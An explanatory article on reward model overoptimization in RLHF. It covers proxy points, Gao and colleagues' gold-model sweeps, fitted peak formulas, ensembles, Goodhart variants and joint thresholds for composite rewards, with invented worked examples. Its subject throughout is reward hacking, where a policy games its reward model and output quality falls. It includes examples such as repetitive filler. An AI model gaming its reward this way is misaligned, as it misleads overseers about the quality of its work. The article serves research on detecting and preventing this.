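# Finding the Score at Which a Component Reward Model Stops Tracking True Quality

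## What is a proxy point?

In language model training, a proxy point is the reward model score at which the true quality of the output peaks. Training that raises the score also improves the answers until this point, after which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They were addressing the now common practice of training one model on several reward models at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, each of which is a good guide only over its own range of scores.

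The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

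### Reward models and the policies they train

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. It learns from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response the person preferred, y₂ the other one and r the score. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ of the difference can serve as a predicted probability that people prefer y₁. Equal scores give 50%; a lead of two points gives about 88%.

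This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and the zero of the scale is a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifts its scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset average 0, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the average score of the untrained starting model to 0. A proxy point of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only for a particular reward model and scale.

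Most work on proxy points trains a language model, called the policy, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores each complete response, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored higher than expected. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

Researchers usually measure how far many such updates have moved the policy by its KL divergence from the initial policy. To estimate this, they sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the initial one, take the logarithm, and average the results. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward as a penalty.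 According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw during training.

Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without updating the policy. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard lowers quality under both methods, but that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted true quality against the reward model's score. This is one argument for stating the limit as a score, as a proxy point does, rather than as a distance.

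### The peak

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and the score that training optimises is called the proxy score. The gold score is whatever a study uses to stand for true quality, which may be human ratings, a larger reward model, or a metric kept out of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Overoptimization is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

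The following table shows an invented training run. Both scores start at 0 and share one scale. The last column gives the correlation between the two scores over a sample of the current policy's responses to many prompts.

| Checkpoint | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap (proxy − gold) | Correlation across responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
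| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The gold score peaks at checkpoint 3, when the proxy score is 1.2. The proxy point is therefore 1.2, and everything after checkpoint 3 is overoptimization. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see no sign of a problem at any point in the run.

The reversal happens because the policy changes while the reward model stays fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes it to distribution shift: as training continues, the responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, and its scores become inaccurate. The policy then gains most from whatever the reward model overrates. Lambert mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and rare tokens that raise the score because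 of a quirk in the reward model's training. He also distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, but the proxy score was never quite the right objective.

Real curves are less clear-cut than the table. Aouad and colleagues note that performance may level off past a certain KL divergence instead of falling, in which case the proxy point is more a range of scores than a single number. The proxy point also depends on how well the reward model was trained. In their theoretical model, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

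### Other senses of "stops tracking"

When people say that a reward model has stopped tracking quality, they may mean the point where the gold score peaks, where the proxy score begins to exceed the gold score, or where the two scores no longer agree on which responses are good.

In the table the gap opens at checkpoint 2, while the answers are still improving. This is normal. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for good responses and partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

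Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The gap widens for as long as optimisation continues, yet the gold score never turns down, so there is no proxy point to find. Since they did observe a downturn in their experiments, noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. The gap has a practical weakness as well. It requires both scores on one scale, and multiplying the gold score by two would change every gap in the table after checkpoint 0 while leaving the peak at checkpoint 3. (Authors also differ over the sign. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward, response by response.)

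Correlation depends on how the proxy and gold scores rank individual responses, not on their averages. The two scores can therefore be far apart and still correlate perfectly, as they do when the gold score is always half the proxy score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one whose reward correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. Optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs that were rare under the base policy, and the correlation breaks down on those outputs.

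The correlation between the proxy and gold scores does not always reach zero at the gold score's peak. Suppose training only reweights the initial policy, multiplying the probability of each response by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The resulting policy exactly maximizes the proxy score minus a KL penalty of weight 1/λ. As λ grows, the mean gold score changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The gold score therefore levels off exactly where that covariance reaches zero, and the two senses of "proxy point" coincide. PPO follows this path only roughly. Also, a correlation pooled over many prompts, like the one in the table, can stay positive well past the peak because responses to easy prompts score high on both measures, so waiting for it to vanish can mean stopping training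 too late.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences". Their evidence came from a series of policies optimised to different strengths, although the phrase sounds like it describes individual responses. People compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. As optimisation increased, the summaries first improved and then got worse, which means the gold score peaked.

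Laidlaw and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for a policy whose true reward has dropped below the base policy's. By that definition, checkpoint 5 in the table is overoptimized but has not hacked its reward, because its gold score of 0.3 is still above the starting value. In their own RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it to 16.81. A developer who checks only whether true reward has fallen below the base policy's will catch the unpenalized run but miss any run that has lost half its gains and is still above that level.

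### Why several rewards need more than one stopping time

Early stopping is the straightforward remedy for overoptimization of a single reward model. It involves collecting fresh human ratings at intervals during training and stopping when they decline, which is expensive but works in principle. This remedy is not available when the reward is a composite.

A composite reward is a weighted sum of component scores, α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …, with weights that the developer fixes before training. This design is useful because each component measures one aspect of a response, and a developer can retrain or replace it without changing the others. The components may also conflict, as when refusing a request raises the safety reward but lowers the helpfulness reward. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the components also stop being useful at different scores.

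In an invented example, two components have equal weight, and the proxy point is 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. A run passes through three checkpoints, with helpfulness at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and safety at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Stopping at the second checkpoint leaves safety at half its proxy point, while stopping at the third leaves helpfulness 0.5 past its proxy point. Early stopping can pick the better of these two, but it can only choose among the checkpoints that the fixed weights produce, and no checkpoint in this run has both components at their proxy points.

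None of this is visible in the sum, which rises from 0.7 to 1.4 to 2.3 and looks like steady progress. A total of 1.8 could mean that both components are exactly at their proxy points, or that helpfulness has risen to 1.6 while safety is stuck at 0.2. Logging each component separately recovers the individual scores but not the proxy points, since all the scores may still be rising. Choosing the weights carefully doesn't solve the problem either, because the best weights for a short run are not the best for a long one. The components may also be correlated, so that training on one changes the score of another. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best pair of scores differed from the two proxy points they had located one reward at a time.

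They used constrained training, which optimises one objective while keeping other scores at, above or below set thresholds. Here the thresholds are the proxy points. Each constrained score has its own weight, a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training in proportion to the violation. If the constraint is "at least 0.8", a safety score of 0.5 falls short by 0.3, so its multiplier rises and pushes the policy towards safety. Once the score exceeds 0.8, the multiplier shrinks, though never below zero. If the constraint is "exactly 0.8", the multiplier can turn negative, and training then pushes a score above 0.8 back down. The variant called ξ-PPO keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial policy while holding every component score at its threshold.

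Other kinds of constrained RLHF also use thresholds, but with a different meaning. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, trains a model for helpfulness while keeping a separately learned harm score under a limit. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the thresholds are minimum performance requirements. Developers set both kinds of threshold as requirements for the model, so meeting one by a wide margin is desirable. A proxy point marks how far a reward model should be trusted, so a score well beyond it is a reason to suspect that the score no longer tracks true quality.

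Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning merely replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of specifying constraints and weights. The objection applies to choosing thresholds, because the proxy score alone doesn't show where the gold score peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that every approach they tried, constrained or not, needs at least some access to the true objective, and they suggest that a well-funded developer could pause training periodically to ask human evaluators. A developer who cannot afford this can use a larger reward model or a held-out metric instead of human ratings, but the resulting proxy point will be where that substitute peaks.

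## How does a gold reward model reveal where quality peaks?

To see where a gold score peaks, a developer has to measure it many times during a run, precisely enough to tell neighbouring checkpoints apart. Doing this with human ratings is so expensive that before 2022 researchers had often noticed overoptimization but had hardly measured it. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the raters with a large reward model, whose scores count as true quality by definition and take only computing time to produce.

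### The sweep

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on instruction-following. Gao and colleagues had a policy write two responses to the same prompt, scored both with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n. Throughout, they recorded the KL divergence and the proxy score, and also the gold score, which the policy never trained on.

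To make scores from different reward models comparable, Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to 0 and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also recalibrated the proxies, because the proxies' training labels did not distinguish narrow wins from large ones, which distorts the size of the score differences a proxy learns. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted preference probabilities best matched the gold model's on held-out comparisons. They made these adjustments after the experiments, and the adjustments do not change which checkpoint has the highest gold score, but they do change the number a developer would record as the proxy point.

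To evaluate best-of-n without drawing new responses for every n, researchers draw one large pool of N responses per prompt and sort it from lowest to highest proxy score. The response in position i has the highest proxy score in a random batch of n from the pool with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the gold score curve for every n up to N. This still takes a lot of compute. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

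The gold-score curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, at 0.55. For this prompt the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do, so its scores may peak at a different point from human ratings.

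### The fitted curves and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. After trying a number of formulas, Gao and colleagues settled on these for the gold score G:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

RL: G = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down.

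Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Alternatives without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

The gains from best-of-n start out proportional to d because of how the highest of N random draws grows with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages close to √(2 log N) when N is large, while the KL divergence, whose square root is d, is close to log N − 1. Even for modest N, the average is nearly proportional to d. The highest of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, and dividing by d gives 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33. If quality were normally distributed,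 selecting with a perfect reward model would therefore increase it almost linearly with d.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at d = α/(2β), and putting this back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper prints α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL the slope is α − β log d − β. It vanishes at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is βd. With invented coefficients:

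| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| d at the peak | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | exp(3 − 1) ≈ 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | about 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 7.4 ≈ 1.5 |

For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which equals 4 nats when n is about 147. RL has no such formula, so the developer looks for the checkpoint whose measured KL is closest to 55 nats.

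Both curves are flat near the top. In the best-of-n example, any n between about 25 and 1,400 keeps the gold score within about 6% of its maximum. In the RL example, the same is true of any KL between 25 and 100 nats. A fit to noisy gold scores can therefore estimate the peak's height well but its position badly. The RL formula is especially sensitive because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β by 5%, from 0.20 to 0.19, moves the peak from 55 to 75 nats. Running the sweep past the peak is safer than extrapolating to it from the early part of the curve.

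### From a KL divergence to a proxy point

Constrained training needs a threshold on the proxy score, so the last step is to look up the policy's proxy score at the peak. Suppose the log of the RL run shows a proxy score of 1.9 at 49 nats (d = 7) and 2.1 at 64 nats (d = 8). The peak at d = 7.4 lies four tenths of the way between them, so the proxy point is about 2.0. The log is a better source for this than a formula, because Gao and colleagues tried to fit the proxy scores and found no satisfactory formula. The scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but extrapolations to higher KL were too low.

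A KL value means little outside the method that produced it, so 55 nats would not work as a general limit. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In RL, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer who applied the 4-nat limit from the best-of-n example to the RL run would stop at a gold score of 0.9 instead of 1.5. KL can also grow through changes that affect neither score. Papers also measure KL differently. Coste and colleagues average half the squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, because the plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can be negative.

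A proxy score carries over from one method to the other better than a KL value does, but not perfectly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score. A best-of-n sweep, which requires no training, therefore gives a first estimate of the proxy point for a PPO run and no more than that. (The same proxy score can also go with different gold scores within one method, a problem for thresholds in general.)

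### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can take more optimisation before true quality peaks. In the RL runs, α was the same for all reward-model sizes, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If β in the RL example falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the peak moves from 55 to about 400 nats and its height doubles from 1.5 to 3.0.

More preference data also helps once there are more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but training on four times as many different comparisons gave a clear improvement. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

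In a 2026 theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues treat the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to any policy. The first comes from the KL budget. With a budget of K nats, a policy can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, which gains at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the preference data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which some fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, and nothing is known about any others. Picking the best of about 2pM responses gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies, so raising the KL budget much above log(pM) at best brings no further gain.

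They tested this with far larger and more recent models than those in the original sweep. The reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a linear function of M.

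The exact form is less certain than that figure suggests. A straight line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. √log M was clearly the better fit only for the two larger proxies. The choice matters little to a developer, since both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal KL-penalised training. They collected no human labels and trained no policies, so whether the rule holds for PPO is still unknown.

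Policy size made less difference than Gao and colleagues had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just made the policy stop sooner. However, it also raised the proxy score at a given KL. If this holds generally, the gold score peaks at the same KL with or without a penalty, but the proxy score at that peak is higher with one. A threshold taken from an unpenalised sweep would then be too low for a penalised run. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily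 on other training settings.

Developers can also replace the reward model partway through, collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if k reward models in succession each cover an equal share of the distance:

G = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then lies at k times the original distance and is k times as high, so in the RL example a second reward model would raise the peak from 1.5 to 3.0. This is a calculated result, not a measured one, and it assumes that every reward model has the same α and β and that distances add up across rounds. The calculation must fail once the rounds become very short.

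### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated the sweep with openly available models and tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, could eliminate the peak. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model 7 billion. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree with each other about 25% of the time. Without this noise, overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500.

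Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. There were three ways of combining their scores for a response:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of their variance, which penalises responses on which the models disagree

The mean offers the least protection, since one model that badly overrates a response can still pull the average up. With noisy labels and best-of-n, using the mean led to overoptimization, while the other two ensemble methods showed no downturn in gold score. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for single reward models by up to 75% with noisy labels and up to 30% with clean ones.

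Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only by adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With that penalty, the ensemble runs stayed close to their best gold score even after 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid a downturn, which reduced performance considerably. As an example of output past the peak, a policy trained on a single reward model without these safeguards was asked for the airport nearest to Seattle. It named the right airport and then repeated over and over that it was "a major hub for a variety of airlines".

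An ensemble that makes the gold score level off instead of falling would remove the need to find the exact proxy score where quality peaks. But the ensemble relies on disagreement among its five models, so it doesn't penalise an error that all five have learned from their shared data. The ensemble experiments were also small, with no reward model above 1.3 billion parameters.

The five reward models differed only in their random seed, but their separate curves show that some overoptimized under best-of-n and others did not. The model with the highest validation loss was among those that did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. The later result suggests that validation loss is too coarse a guide, and that a retrained reward model needs a new sweep to locate its proxy point, even if its training data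 are unchanged.

### Why the gold score turns down at all

Errors in a reward model are not enough to produce a peak in quality. In the mildest case, the proxy overrates every response by the same amount. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such a proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n cannot lower quality however large the error is.

Independent, normally distributed noise does not cause a downturn either. Gao and colleagues call this case regressional Goodhart, because the expected rise in gold score per extra point of proxy score is the slope of the regression of gold on proxy. That slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because the noise is independent, the covariance is Var(gold), so the slope is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is positive however large the noise. The theory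 of Aouad and colleagues has no downturn either. Their proxy is the best estimate of quality that the comparisons allow, so any policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score. Optimising this proxy harder may stop improving the gold score, but it does not lower it on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the proxy score's rise that doesn't appear in the gold score to this kind of noise. They attribute the bending, measured by β, mostly to errors from distribution shift, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

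Another explanation is how the reward model's errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, large errors are very rare, so an extreme proxy score probably comes partly from real quality. If they are heavy-tailed, an error of 10 may be almost as common as an error of 9. Being one point better then hardly improves a response's chance of an extreme score, and the highest scores go to the responses the reward model overrates most. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. A policy can raise its average proxy score by a fixed amount by shifting a tiny probability, of order 1/t, onto responses with scores above t. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero and the gold score stays about where it began.

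Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the consequences for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses whose proxy score is at quantile u for their prompt, so that u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of the others. The expected quality of the selected response is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

The factor N·u^(N−1) concentrates weight at the top of the range. At N = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of responses. V can decline only if Q does, meaning that the highest-scoring responses are worse than those slightly below them.

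| Error in the proxy score | Quality under best-of-n as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with tails that fall off exponentially | Rises and levels off |
| Student-t, with heavy tails | Rises, then falls back to the initial policy's average |
| Normal, but largest for poor responses | Can fall below the initial policy's average |

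The quality curve can take several shapes besides a single hump. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable, but also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

Heavy tails do not seem to be the main cause in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

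They conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from errors that depend on quality, as in the last row of the table. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed and the reward model errs only on middling responses, where its errors average zero and have no heavy tails. The most extreme scores nevertheless go to middling responses, so in the limit of strong selection, the selected responses are no better than average. Standard accuracy tests can miss such a fault. In simulations where the noise was largest for poor responses, Gui and colleagues found downturns even with a proxy that ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

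They found few downturns on real tasks. Their largest comparison covered 65 combinations of task and reward model, with checkable correctness as the gold score, and every failure was in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen six percentage points below that peak.

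These results cover a shorter range than the original sweep by Gao and colleagues, which reached 10 nats. The 65 combinations had 32 responses per prompt, which corresponds to only 2.5 nats, and the mathematics test reached about 4.5. Quality can peak beyond the end of any sweep. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, quality was still rising at N = 512, although it must eventually fall because the noise had mildly heavy tails. If the gold score is still rising when a sweep ends, the last proxy score measured is only a lower bound on the proxy point.

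## How are the proxy points of several correlated reward models found?

A composite reward needs a proxy point for each component. If the best score on one component depends on the score on another, sweeping each component separately gives the wrong thresholds, so Moskovitz and colleagues located the proxy points jointly. They recorded every component score and the gold score along several training runs, fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from the component scores, and used the component scores at the surface's highest point as the proxy points. To their knowledge, this was the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards.

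### Why the joint peak differs from the separate ones

Suppose a composite has two component scores, x and y, which both start at 0, and the gold score is

G = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2

Raising each component's score improves quality at first, but the squared terms shrink the benefit of each further point until none is left. The last term makes the components partly redundant, so an extra point of x is worth less when y is high. Two reward models that both favour detailed answers might behave like this.

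If a developer trains on x alone and y stays at 0, the gold score is x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1. Training on y alone gives a peak at y = 1. At the joint peak, the slope must be zero in both directions:

1 − x − y/2 = 0

1 − y − x/2 = 0

The solution is x = y = 2/3, where the gold score is 2/3. With both thresholds at 1, the gold score would be only 1/2, the same as with either reward model alone, so adding the second would not improve it.

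The two scores in this calculation are not correlated, since y stays at 0 while x rises. The peak moves because of the xy term, which is an interaction in the gold score. Correlation has a separate effect. If training on x also changes y, by c points for every point of x, the gold score during the sweep is

G = (1 + c)x − (1 + c + c²)x²/2

and it peaks at x = (1 + c)/(1 + c + c²).

| While training raises x | x at the peak | y at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
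|---|---|---|---|
| y stays at 0 (c = 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| y rises half as fast (c = 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| y rises equally fast (c = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| y falls half as fast (c = −0.5) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 |

When y rises as fast as x, the run passes through the joint peak, and a single-reward sweep finds the right threshold. The last row gives the same value of x, but there y is falling, and the damage from that ends the improvement early. A developer who logs only x cannot tell these two cases apart.

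Correlation can also shift the peak of a sweep when there is no interaction. Without the xy term, the joint peak is at x = y = 1, but a sweep in which y rises half as fast as x peaks at x = 1.2. Raising x stops helping at x = 1, but y is only 0.5 there, and raising it still improves the answers enough to hide the initial harm from x.

Joint thresholds can also be higher than the separate ones. If the last term is +xy/2, so that each component makes the other more useful, the joint peak is at x = y = 2, twice the score at which either reward peaks alone.

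### The DailyDialog experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues used DailyDialog, a dataset of transcribed conversations between people. The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It received up to five utterances of a conversation and had to produce the next one. They used about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

One component reward was METEOR, a machine translation metric that compares the generated reply with the reference reply from the transcript, based on matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The other came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify utterances by intent, such as informing or asking a question. A reply scores 1 if its intent matches that of the reference reply and 0 otherwise, so an average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of replies match.

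Neither component is a reward model fitted to human preferences. Both compare the reply with the same reference, which is a plausible reason for their correlation.

The gold score, which the paper calls the evaluation score, averages six other metrics. Three measure word overlap with the reference reply: BLEU, SacreBLEU (a standardised version of BLEU) and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. The other three measure diversity. They are the number of distinct three-word sequences, the number of such sequences that occur only once, and the length of the longest reply. Each metric is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then

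evaluation score = ½ × (mean of the overlap metrics) + ½ × (mean of the diversity metrics)

The rescaling uses the lowest and highest values seen in the single-reward training runs, so those values affect how much each metric counts. If one unusual run doubled a metric's range, every difference in that metric would count half as much, and the peak of the evaluation score could move.

For the sweeps, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone, without a KL penalty. They used five random seeds for each reward, for ten runs in total. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU, so all ten took 80 to 100 GPU-hours. In both sweeps, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the trained reward increased, and it followed the same pattern when plotted against KL divergence.

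### From ten runs to one pair of thresholds

The procedure has two phases, and the proxy points come out of the first:

1. Train on each reward alone, and at regular intervals record all the component scores and the evaluation score.
2. Pool the measurements from all runs and fit a function f that predicts the evaluation score from the component scores, by minimising the average squared error.
3. Hide the parts of the fitted surface where there are few measurements.
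4. Take the highest point that remains. Its coordinates are the proxy points.

The second phase is constrained training with these proxy points as thresholds.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 10 for f. With two component scores, it has 66 coefficients, which are fitted to 200 data points, 20 from each of ten runs. A polynomial this flexible can fit a complicated surface, but it can also rise or fall sharply just outside the data, so the highest point of the raw fit might lie at scores no policy has reached.

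The third step guards against this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps together to estimate how densely the data cover each part of the plane. Moskovitz and colleagues hid the surface wherever the density was below 50 per square unit. They call the approach "purely heuristic", and the cut-off is meaningful only on the two scales they used. If they had expressed METEOR as a percentage, every density would have been 100 times lower, and the equivalent cut-off would have been 0.5.

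They tried finding the highest point with a numerical optimiser and with a simple search over the grid of points used to plot the surface. The results hardly differed, so they used the grid search. The thresholds in their list of training settings are 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The paper marks the two single-reward peaks as dashed lines on a plot but does not give their values, so it is hard to judge how far the joint pair lies from them. The METEOR-only curve covers scores from roughly 0.18 to 0.23 and starts to fall before its end, so the joint METEOR threshold is probably slightly higher than the single-reward peak, as in the invented case where each component makes the other more useful.

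### How well the data determine the joint peak

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the maximum is a point on the fitted surface that none of the individual runs reached. This is not a fault in itself, since the fit is meant to predict combinations that nobody has tried. But the thresholds are only as good as the interpolation between runs, and single-reward runs are a poor basis for interpolation.

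The invented surface shows why. Suppose a developer trains once on x, with y staying at 0, and once on y, with x staying at 0. The product xy is then zero at every measurement, so surfaces with −xy/2, no xy term and +xy/2 all fit the data perfectly, however many measurements the developer takes along those two runs. Yet their joint peaks are at 2/3, 1 and 2 respectively.

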